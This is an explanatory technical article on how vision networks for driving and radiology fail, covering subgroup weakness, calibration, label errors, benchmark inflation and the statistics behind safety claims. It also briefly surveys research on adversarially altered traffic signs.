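Training minimises the average loss, and learning a rare group well lowers that average only slightly. Test scores are also averages, so they can hide poor performance on the rare group. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m lost 24% of its mAP in snow overall, but nothing on cars and 58% on buses.

A network may perform worst on the patients who need it most. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Oakden-Rayner and others in which a convolutional network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Doctors have already found and treated the collapsed lung in a patient with a drain, so the patients who need the network are those without one. But in the test set that Pedersen and colleagues used, 63% of the positive images showed a drain. MedCLIP had a much smaller gap, with an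 AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without, though the true gap is uncertain because some of the drain labels were wrong.

Testers can address this by reporting results for each group separately, but they need to know the groups and have enough cases in each. YOLO11m's mAP on trucks fell by 91% at night, but those images contained only 22 trucks, of which it found five. Finding one more would have raised the detection rate by nearly five percentage points. For one X-ray machine, Pedersen and colleagues had only four images that showed a collapsed lung, too few to draw any conclusions about that machine.

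When a network performs poorly on one group, developers can collect more examples of that group or give it more weight in the loss. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn that this can worsen results for other groups, so every group needs to be retested.

### Objects absent from training

The softmax formula divides 100% among the classes the network was trained on and leaves no share for other kinds of object. Suppose a detector has never been trained on electric scooters, and a scooter rider gets scores of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 1 for background. Softmax turns these into 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the detector labels the rider a pedestrian with high confidence. The driving software may then predict that the rider will move at walking speed. If background gets the highest score instead, the detector outputs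 no detection for the rider.

A network can fail on kinds of objects that were missing from its training data. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch give the examples of electric scooters, when they first appeared, and an unfamiliar road sign that means stop. They don't measure this failure, and a test on known classes can't measure it either. A developer can simulate it by removing one class from the training images and then testing on that class. The failure shows up as a wrong label given steadily and confidently, or as no box around an obvious object. Adding the new object to the training set fixes the problem only for that object. A second sensor such as lidar can help with others, because it can detect something solid in the road without identifying it. Some systems also have a monitor that checks for unfamiliar input while they run.

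### Overconfidence

Training keeps rewarding a network for pushing the probability of the correct class towards 100%, even on images it already gets right. Its confidence becomes very high, and stays high on unfamiliar images, where it is wrong more often. Testers measure this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share that was correct, and average the gaps. If 70% of the pixels classified with 90% confidence are correct, the gap for that group is 0.2.

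Newer designs also become poorly calibrated when conditions change. When de Jorge and colleagues tested road-scene networks in bad weather instead of good, calibration error grew about fortyfold for all of them, including the transformers whose accuracy held up best. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) compared image classifiers under several kinds of shift and found that neither CNNs nor transformers were consistently better calibrated.

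In object detection, calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector returns, so it can be low even when the detector misses many objects. At night, YOLO11m lost over half its mAP, yet its calibration error fell from 0.021 to 0.014.

Temperature scaling, the usual fix, divides all scores by one constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the U-Net example give 51%, 31% and 19% instead of 67%, 24% and 9%. This changes the confidence but not the label. The developer chooses the constant using images from familiar conditions, and de Jorge and colleagues found that it helped only marginally under shift. Setting a separate constant for each pixel, based on the image's content, worked better, especially under strong shift.

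A threshold chosen at one site may not suit another, because the same confidence score can mean something different there. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional networks on each of four X-ray collections and kept the thresholds fixed when they tested elsewhere. For a ResNet-50 trained on images from Stanford Hospital, the average detection rate rose from 84% there to 90% on images from a Boston hospital, but the share of negative images it wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 68%. A sudden surge in alerts at a new hospital is therefore a reason to check the threshold against local images.

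### Instability under small changes

A detector can also give different answers to two images that look the same to a person. One reason is that it draws a box only when its confidence in an object passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the box appears and disappears as the confidence drifts between 0.52 and 0.48. Another reason is that every layer sums many products, so slight changes in many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which pasting a guitar over a photograph of a monkey made a network detect a person.

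Lin and colleagues measured instability in 110 videos of ultrasound examinations. In each, the clinician froze the picture and then added text and measuring marks. The anatomy stayed the same, but the network's outline changed. For the cervix, the outlines from before and after the marks were added had a Dice score of only 0.82, compared with 0.97 for a network trained on images without marks. For the fetal head, training on images without marks raised the score from 0.89 to 0.98. Nobody had erased anything from these pictures, so the result also supports the shortcut explanation.

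In a car, this weakness shows up as a confidence score that jumps between neighbouring frames or a bounding box that flickers. Still images can reveal it too. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) comes with a software library that degrades photographs in increasing steps, so a tester can see at which step detections start to disappear.

### Deliberately altered objects

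Some people may exploit this instability by altering a real object so that a network misreads it. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks using traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered signs could consistently cause errors in a commercial system in a car on the road.

That result did not hold for commercial systems in general. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks from the academic literature, mainly ones meant to make a real sign undetectable, on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked reliably against particular products but did not transfer well to others, and overall success was much lower than laboratory results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so failing to detect it in later frames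 has little effect.

A tester should suspect an altered object if the system fails at one sign on every approach but reads similar signs nearby correctly. Developers can train the network on altered images, but Abrecht and colleagues note that this may reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. They also suggest combining several sensors. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rate the risk to self-driving cars as high. They base this rating on their judgement of possible harm and feasibility, not on a count of incidents.

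### Wrong and inconsistent labels

A network learns the mistakes in its training labels. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, the test counts the network's errors as correct. Wrong labels also limit how low a miss rate a test can verify. If 1% of the "pedestrians" in a test set are really posts, a perfect detector will appear to miss 1% of pedestrians, so the set can't verify a limit of one miss in 100,000.

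Large X-ray collections are prone to labelling errors because software extracts the labels from doctors' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan show a report that the software labelled as pneumonia, although it concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". They also asked two radiologists to review labels from two of the collections, and the radiologists disagreed with many of the labels. Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. Of five images they examined closely, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

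Adding data with automatic labels can make a network worse. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity* describes a network whose results fell considerably for four of nine diseases after its developers added images from CheXpert, one such collection. The patients in CheXpert were also much older, so the labels may not be the only cause.

To find the problem, a developer can have two experts independently label the same random sample, then measure how often they disagree with each other and with the existing labels. Images where the network's prediction is confident but differs from the label are also worth rechecking. Rafferty and Rajan recommend expert review of a representative sample and keeping "uncertain" as a separate label, but they do not measure how much either would improve a network.

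### Faults in preprocessing and integration

Before an image reaches the network, other software crops, resizes and pads it, and a fault in that software can look like a weakness in the network. Lin and colleagues traced one such failure in a U-Net that outlines skin lesions. Like many convolutional networks, it padded the edges of each image with zeros. The lesion was nearly always in the middle of the training photographs, so the network learned to associate nearby zeros with healthy skin. When they cut the test images into quarters, which put many lesions at the edge, the network marked almost nothing there. Training on randomly cropped images removed the problem, but fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had used random cropping.

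Padding can also harm networks that use attention, for a different reason. *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026) examined a network that took MRI scans as cubes 128 voxels wide. Of 247 test scans, 193 were too thin and had to be padded with zeros, which drew attention away from the tissue. Reshaping the input block to fit the scans raised the number of tumours found from 219 to 225, cutting the miss rate from 11% to 9%. Results improved most for scans where padding had filled at least half the cube.

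In both cases, plotting errors against distance from the edge, or against the amount of padding, would have revealed the cause, which an overall score would not. A free tool described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* standardises X-rays and flags suspicious ones for a person to check before training.

Integration faults arise after the network has produced its output. Pavlitska and colleagues list late outputs as a hazard. Shrinking the network makes it faster but usually less accurate or less robust. The developer therefore has to time and test the final version on the computer that will run it.

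### Checking the catalogue against the Bosch list

Abrecht and colleagues set out 14 safety concerns for neural networks in self-driving perception, after discussions with safety experts. Most correspond to a failure described above:

| Source of the problem | Concerns on the list | Related failures |
|---|---|---|
| The open world | Operating conditions too complex to specify fully; training data that do not cover them; change over time | Absent objects; distribution shift |
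| Data | Leakage between training and test sets; poor labels; bias; mismatch between training images and those in use | Wrong labels; weak groups; distribution shift |
| The network | Side effects of design choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility | Overconfidence; instability; altered objects |
| Evaluation | Gaps between intended, specified and learned behaviour; scores that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases | Shortcuts; weak groups |

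Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training process, for example when nearly identical frames from one drive end up in both sets. The network then scores well on images it has in effect already seen, so other failures can go unnoticed. In Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, each city appears in only one set, which prevents this. Zech and colleagues likewise kept each patient in only one set at the two hospitals that recorded patients' identities.

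Errors in these networks are harder to trace because nobody can tell from the weights what a network relies on. Developers have to find out by experiment whether, for example, it uses the lungs in an X-ray or the letters in the corner.

Pavlitska and colleagues also count implausible outputs as failures, such as a pedestrian detected floating in mid-air. These are among the easier failures to catch, because a separate program can reject detections that break simple physical rules. But it must do so cautiously, because a real person on a ladder or lorry bed may break the same rules.

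## What benchmark scores say about errors in use

A benchmark score is an average over one set of images, but a system in use processes a different set. Part of the gap between the score and the error rate in use comes from this difference. Hard conditions may be more common in use, which raises the error rate even if the network handles each condition exactly as well as it did in the test.

### The mix of conditions

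The error rate in use is the average of the error rates in each condition, weighted by the share of use in that condition. For example, a detector might miss 2% of pedestrians by day and 12% at night (invented figures). On a test set with 90% of its pedestrians in daylight, it would miss 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. In a fleet that encounters 60% of its pedestrians by day, the same detector would miss 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%.

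A buyer who knows only that a network misses 3% of people on the test cannot calculate how many it will miss in the fleet. If 10% of the people in the test and 40% of those the fleet encounters appear at night, a network that misses 3% both by day and at night would miss 3% in the fleet too. A network that misses nobody by day and 30% at night would also miss 3% on the test, but 12% in the fleet.

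The mix of day and night images can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. A second detector that misses 3% by day and 6% at night misses 3.3% on the test set, slightly more than the first. In the fleet, it misses 4.2% and the first misses 6%.

A benchmark score doesn't reflect conditions that are missing from the test. Pedestrian benchmarks usually report a miss rate averaged over threshold settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. The headline figure often covers only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports results for Cascade R-CNN, a convolutional detector, on Caltech, a set of street video from Los Angeles. The detector's miss rate was 6.2% on the headline group and 55.3% on pedestrians who were only 20% to 65% visible. If a fifth of the pedestrians a car met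 were hidden to that degree and the rest were like the headline group, the combined miss rate would be roughly 16%. On another dataset, EuroCity Persons, the paper compares detectors only on daytime images, as is usual.

### Faults in the test itself

Reweighting works only if the test measured the error in each condition correctly. Leakage between the training and test sets can make the measured error too low. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2026 review, gives an example from MRI. If a developer splits the scans by slice instead of by patient, nearly identical slices from one patient can end up in both sets. The review cites experiments in which this considerably inflated the reported performance.

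Public collections carry a similar risk, because anyone can train on them. In *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed studies of software that reads mammograms. They did not accept tests on the main public collections as independent, because developers use those collections so heavily for training. They excluded 12 of the 25 studies they examined in detail because the software had been tested only on part of the dataset that supplied its training images.

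Repeated tuning also inflates benchmark scores. Developers train many versions of a network and keep the one that scores best, so part of the winning score is luck. The effect is largest when there are few examples for choosing between versions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways of removing shortcuts, and in most of its datasets the rarest groups had only two examples for choosing between versions. On a yes-or-no task, a version that guesses has a one in four chance of getting both right. If 20 versions guess independently, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. Across the study's experiments, scores on the data used for choosing were well above the final test scores.

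Researchers across a field can also tune their designs to one benchmark. Robinson and colleagues conclude that current detector designs and training schedules are tailored to COCO. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) compared detectors on 100 smaller datasets from practical uses such as industry, medicine and aerial photography. YOLOv11 beats its predecessor YOLOv8 on COCO, but the two performed about the same on these datasets at all three model sizes tested. The paper suggests that newer YOLO networks may be overfitted to COCO. Roboflow, which created the benchmark, also publishes a competing detector, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

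Wrong test labels can cause correct answers to be scored as errors. They can also hide errors that the network learned from training labels with the same mistakes. Even a correctly measured score may not reflect how much harm errors would cause, since a detector can score well and still miss the one car on a collision course.

### New photographs for an old benchmark

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set to measure how much such faults inflate scores on the benchmark. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers then selected images under the original instructions. The networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, with the best one falling from 83% to 72%, so the original scores were not a fair guide to performance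 on new images.

Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts: tuning to the old test set, chance in drawing the new one, and a real difference between the two kinds of images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way, which is too little to explain the drop. If tuning were the cause, later networks, which had been through more rounds of it, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, new accuracy was about 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, so each point gained on the old set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. The experiment can't rule out that tuning contributed equally to every network's drop, but the most likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder.

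Recht and colleagues also showed how much accuracy depends on which images are chosen for a test. For each candidate photograph, they knew what share of crowd workers had said it showed the named object. They built three test sets from the same pool, with average shares of 73%, 85% and 93%, and removed wrongly labelled images from each. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. That 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding the very oldest designs. A supplier who discards blurred or ambiguous images before testing can therefore raise a model's score by as much as years of research would.

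### Accuracy on the line

Despite the large loss of accuracy, the networks ranked in nearly the same order on the new photographs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of datasets, they plotted the models' accuracy on images like the training images (in-house accuracy) against their accuracy on images from a new source. The points often fell close to a straight line, with an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.996 for 219 models on the two ImageNet test sets and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras in new places, R² was 0.88 for pretrained models but only 0.54 for those trained from scratch.

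Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce such a line. Each network has a skill s, and each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average accuracy over the images is Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)). Applying the inverse of Φ to this accuracy gives z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with skill on any test set. Plotting the networks' z values on one test set against their z values on another therefore gives a straight line.

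Suppose a new test set has the same spread of difficulty but is hard enough to lower every network's z by 0.4. A network with 83% accuracy (z = 0.95) drops to 71%, and one with 70% (z = 0.52) drops to 55%, so their ranking stays the same even though both do much worse.

The model assumes that the same images are hard for all networks, but this can be false when networks use shortcuts. For example, an X-ray without a chest drain is hard for a network that relies on drains, but no harder than usual for one that doesn't. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, but it suggests where to expect exceptions.

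Miller, Taori and colleagues tested networks on Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Among networks with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy at the training hospitals was therefore almost useless for choosing between these networks. The hospitals stained and imaged their tissue differently. Heavy data augmentation narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

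*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that scores on new images rose with in-house scores for only some pairs of datasets. For others, networks with nearly equal in-house scores had very different scores on new images, as in Camelyon17. For others still, every network did poorly on the new images, or the two scores were almost unrelated. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues showed that networks with higher in-house scores can even do worse on new real-world data. In that case, a developer who picks the network with the best in-house score will reject the ones that work best elsewhere.

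A detector's benchmark score can rise while its performance on other images falls. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) shows this with road vehicles. When researchers strengthened the link between a vehicle's colour and its class from 0.75 to 0.9, the score for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias and fell by 21% on images without it. The detector had come to rely more on colour, which helped only on the biased images.

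### When an average conceals the exceptions

A strong correlation between in-house accuracy and accuracy on new images can be a product of averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,800 networks that classify chest X-rays as with or without a finding. The training images came from four public collections and the new ones from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Over all 71,433 new images, in-house and new accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the new images, the correlation was −0.60, so networks with better in-house scores tended to do worse on that subset.

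One network can score higher than another overall but be less accurate on most of the images. In an invented example, network A gets 70% right and network B 68% on three quarters of the new images. On the remaining quarter, A gets 60% and B 90%. Overall, A scores 67.5% and B 73.5%.

Salaudeen and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for the subset with the most negative correlation. Two checks suggest that they didn't simply select noise. They tested the subset on networks that had played no part in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, were more common in the subset (68%, against 61% overall). The size of the reversal depends on the data, and in PACS, a set of photographs, drawings and paintings, they found a clear reversal only in subsets of less than a tenth of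 the images. A hospital therefore can't assume that the overall ranking holds for its own patients, or that they resemble the worst subset.

### Detectors on other datasets

For detectors, the ranking is less stable than the ImageNet results suggest. Hasan and colleagues trained the same pedestrian detectors on two collections and tested them on Caltech, with these miss rates for the headline group:

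| Detector | Trained on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| ALFNet | 6.1% | 17.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 11.8% |

The top three are specialised pedestrian detectors, and their miss rates more than doubled when they were trained on CityPersons, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. Cascade R-CNN, a general detector, moved from fourth place to first. Poor training data probably doesn't explain this, because CityPersons is the more varied collection and shows far more people per image.

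Hasan and colleagues blame design choices fitted to particular benchmarks, such as the shapes of the reference boxes. A comparison of two versions of Faster R-CNN with the same convolutional layers supports this. The version adapted to pedestrian benchmarks had a lower miss rate than the other when both were trained on Caltech (8.7% against 12.2%), but a higher one when both were trained on CityPersons (21.1% against 17.6%). This is direct evidence of tuning to a benchmark, though Recht and colleagues found no sign of it on ImageNet.

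Newer detectors also lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports that a YOLOv7 detector trained only on KITTI scored 11.1% mAP for pedestrians on BDD100K, a collection of American driving video, 56.2 points below its score on KITTI. The researchers deliberately started from random weights, so the loss is probably larger than it would be for a commercial detector, which would normally start from a pretrained network. More training data may not help if it is the wrong kind. In *Descriptor* (2026), a comparison of infrared and ordinary-camera datasets, detectors trained on LLVIP found people poorly in the other datasets, even though LLVIP is far larger than most of them.

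Some of the measured drop in scores could come from labels instead of images, because two datasets may use different names for the same object. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) checked this with Faster R-CNN in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained one copy on each of four datasets, two of everyday scenes and two of driving, and tested every copy on all four. Accepting labels with a similar meaning raised the scores consistently, but only by a limited amount. The lowest scores, from detectors trained on driving scenes and tested on everyday ones, remained low. Scores dropped less when detectors were tested on a different dataset of the same kind.

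Averaged scores can understate how much a detector worsens under changed conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors that look for landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots, and every detector did worse when conditions changed. The large version of RF-DETR, one of the best current detectors, fell only from 63.1 to 62.3 mAP averaged over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, but it fell from 88.0 to 79.9 at an IoU of 0.5 alone. The small change in the averaged score is misleading because the more lenient score at 0.5 better reflects whether the detector found the mine at all.

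The type of network is a poor guide to which detectors will stay accurate under shift. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) found in *Pedestrian Detection*, a follow-up to their pedestrian study, that convolutional networks performed better under large shifts than a transformer did. In *SULAND v2*, the transformer RF-DETR kept its accuracy best, but another transformer, RT-DETR, lost accuracy along with most of the YOLO detectors.

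*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 segmentation networks and 61 detection networks. It records each network's worst score across many kinds of artificial image damage, such as blur, noise and added snow. Over the years, these worst-case scores have risen more slowly than ordinary benchmark scores. For segmentation, the two scores were somewhat correlated, and networks built on transformers did significantly better in the worst case. Choosing a network with a higher benchmark score therefore helps somewhat, but part of its advantage may disappear in bad conditions.

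### Radiology networks at other hospitals

Most evidence from medicine uses the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged at every threshold. If the AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.83, the network ranks the healthy patient as more likely to be sick in 17 of every 100 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, instead of 7.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published from 2015 to early 2021, that had tested diagnostic networks on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 performed worse on outside data than on in-house data. On a scale from 0 to 1, such as AUROC, 42 (49%) dropped by at least 0.05 and 21 (24%) by at least 0.10. The review found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a buyer could not have predicted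 from a study's design which algorithms would perform as well on outside data.

A broader review by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found similar results. It covered 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, many of them on segmentation. The reviewers could directly compare in-house and external results in 77 of these papers. Performance fell by 6% on average, and individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77, the loss was 10% or less. Kelly and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, so the true average loss may be larger. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share some studies, so they are not fully independent evidence.

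Some systems did well in more than one country. In a review by Anderson and colleagues, a combination of eight mammogram networks had an AUROC of 0.92 on Swedish screening images and 0.90 on American ones. However, all 13 studies in the review used previously collected images, and nine may have selected patients in ways that biased the results or limited their relevance.

These reviews describe networks that are now at least five years old. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* still relies on Yu and colleagues for how much performance drops on external data, and the newer evidence comes mainly from individual experiments. In the largest, reported in *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) compared 44 chest X-ray networks, including many transformers. In-house AUROC correlated at 0.79 to 0.83 with AUROC on three outside collections, but at only 0.45 with AUROC on a fourth. That fourth collection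 tests only for pneumonia, while the in-house score averaged 14 findings, so the two scores measured different things. The high correlations are partly due to the wide range of networks, which included several weak ones that had never been fully trained for the task. For one of the three collections, VinDr-CXR, the test used only the 5,685 of 18,000 images on which all labellers agreed, and these are probably easier than average.

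The ranking of two good networks can change on a new dataset. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, swapped ranks at detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) when researchers tested them on the MIMIC-CXR chest X-ray dataset. Heat maps showed that DenseNet-121 focused on the upper right lung both when it detected a pneumothorax correctly and when it raised a false alarm. It may have learned where a pneumothorax usually appeared in the training images.

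Mahbub and Biswas also propose a way to rank networks without outside images. They run each network on pairs of X-rays of the same patient taken at different times, and on pairs from different patients. The score is 1 − SV/AV, where SV is the average squared difference between the network's outputs for the same patient and AV is the average for different patients. A low score means that the outputs differ nearly as much between X-rays of one patient as between patients, which suggests that they depend on things like positioning or exposure. On the three outside collections, the score ranked networks about as well as in-house AUROC did, with no significant difference. Because it needs no labels, it is useful mainly where in-house labels are unreliable.

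A steady AUROC can also hide the threshold problem described earlier. If a new scanner raises every confidence score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but doctors receive more false alarms at the same threshold.

### When a score predicts use

A score predicts the error rate in use when the test images come from the operating conditions, the developer kept them out of training and tuning, and the test ran at the threshold that the product uses. If only the mix of conditions differs between the test and actual use, the user can correct for it, provided the supplier reports the error for each condition. No standard correction exists for a new hospital, city or camera. Subtracting the 6% average reported by Kelly and colleagues would be far too little for some of the networks they reviewed and unnecessary for others.

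Benchmark scores are more reliable for choosing between networks than for predicting how often a network will make errors in use, especially when the gap in scores is large and the new images resemble the old ones. Small gaps are weak evidence that one network is better. On the original ImageNet test, the top network led the fourth by 0.4 points, but both scored 72.2% on the new photographs. Even large gaps can mislead if the networks rely on different shortcuts, if a new site prepares its images differently, or if one network was designed around the benchmark.

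With no other information, choosing the network with the higher in-house score is still sensible, and *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* recommends it despite the many exceptions it found. The same study found that accuracy on other shifted data, which the network had not trained on, was a better predictor. A hospital choosing between two networks should therefore give more weight to results from several outside hospitals than to a higher score at the developer's hospital, even if it differs somewhat from all of them.

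## Designing tests that support a safety claim

A developer who claims that a detector misses at most one in 100,000 pedestrian encounters needs a test that a worse detector would probably fail, and most benchmarks are too small to provide one.

### Setting up the test

The developer first divides the operating conditions into slices, such as night driving in rain, or small tumours on one make of scanner. Every added property multiplies the number of slices, so four kinds of weather, three light levels and five kinds of road user make 60. Few developers can fill every slice with test data, so they have to pick the ones where they expect the most errors or the worst harm. They should fix the list before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a grouping that makes the network look good.

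Next, the developer collects cases for each slice and records the pass mark, the software version, the confidence threshold and the definition of a miss. A separate team holds the test images and labels, and the engineers building the network see only the final result. If they study the failed cases to improve the network, they need a new test set for the next version.

Repeated attempts weaken a test even if each attempt uses fresh cases. If 20 versions of a network each have a miss rate exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

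The report then gives each slice its own result and uncertainty. In this invented example, a hospital wants 95% confidence that a network misses at most 5% of tumours in every slice, and each patient has one tumour:

| Slice | Patients | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours over 3 cm | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | Yes |
| Tumours under 1 cm | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% | Not shown |
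| Scanner B, all sizes | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% | Not shown |

If the true miss rate were above the upper bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The network missed nothing on scanner B, but it was tested on only 40 patients there, and the hospital needs at least 59 to support the claim, even with no misses.

### The rule of three

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

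Setting 3/n to one in 100,000 gives n = 300,000, so the developer of the pedestrian detector needs about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 474,000 encounters, and two raise it to about 630,000.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses one encounter in a million, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing such a test over 300,000 encounters. If the developer plans for 474,000 encounters and allows one miss, the same detector has an 8% chance of failing. The developer has to choose between these plans before testing, because extending the shorter test after a miss gives a bad detector a second chance to pass.

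Requiring each of ten slices to meet the limit separately increases the test to 3 million encounters, and the detector that is ten times better than required then has only a 5% chance of completing it without a miss. If the limit applies to the average over ten equally common slices, 30,000 encounters in each are enough, but the bound on the miss rate for any single slice is then only one in 10,000.

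Averaging those ten bounds would also give one in 10,000 for the whole, ten times higher than the pooled data justify. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes this drawback of the rule: combining several conservative bounds makes the result even more conservative. The developer should therefore calculate the overall bound from the pooled encounters and report the bound for each slice beside it.

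With so few misses allowed, the labels have to be nearly perfect. Checking every apparent miss removes the label errors that count against the detector. Someone also has to look for pedestrians the labellers overlooked, because the test cannot record a miss for an unlabelled person.

### Why frames and scan images are not separate trials

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At ten frames a second, 300,000 frames are just over eight hours of video. If that video contains 50 encounters and the detector misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%, not the one in 100,000 that results from counting each frame as a trial.

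Images from the same scan are not independent tests. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 100 patients with 50 images each and finds no failures. Counting 5,000 images gives a 95% upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate, while counting 100 patients gives 3%. If the results within a patient are only partly correlated, statisticians estimate the number of independent images by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 images are equivalent to about 196 independent ones.

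A hundred patients from one hospital share its scanners and scanning routines, so they are a sample of only one hospital when the claim is about hospitals in general. Pedestrians filmed on one street on one evening present the same problem.

### The 275-million-mile result

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculates how many miles a self-driving fleet must drive to support a safety claim. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of driving one mile without a death was R = 1 − 1.09 × 10^-8, and the chance of driving n such miles in a row was R^n. To show with confidence C that its death rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a death. For C = 95%, this is −2.996 / (−1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need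 about 12.5 years.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet is really 20% safer, it must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer at all. Testing the rates of more common events takes far less driving. With no failures, 3.9 million miles are enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million are enough for reported crashes. But a low crash rate does not prove a low death rate, because self-driving cars may have a different mix of minor and severe crashes.

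The argument shows that a test drive without deaths proves little, not that any car is unsafe. It also assumes that all miles are equally risky and that the software stays the same, although developers update it often. The human death rate used as the benchmark changes too, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation applies to driving before release, and a company that already operates a large fleet can use its crash statistics instead.

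Kalra and Paddock also leave out what a developer already knows about the car before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls it more realistic to ask how much the test miles add to earlier evidence. In a simple Bayesian version, if laboratory and track tests justify as much confidence as 200,000 encounters without a miss, the developer needs only 100,000 more instead of 300,000.

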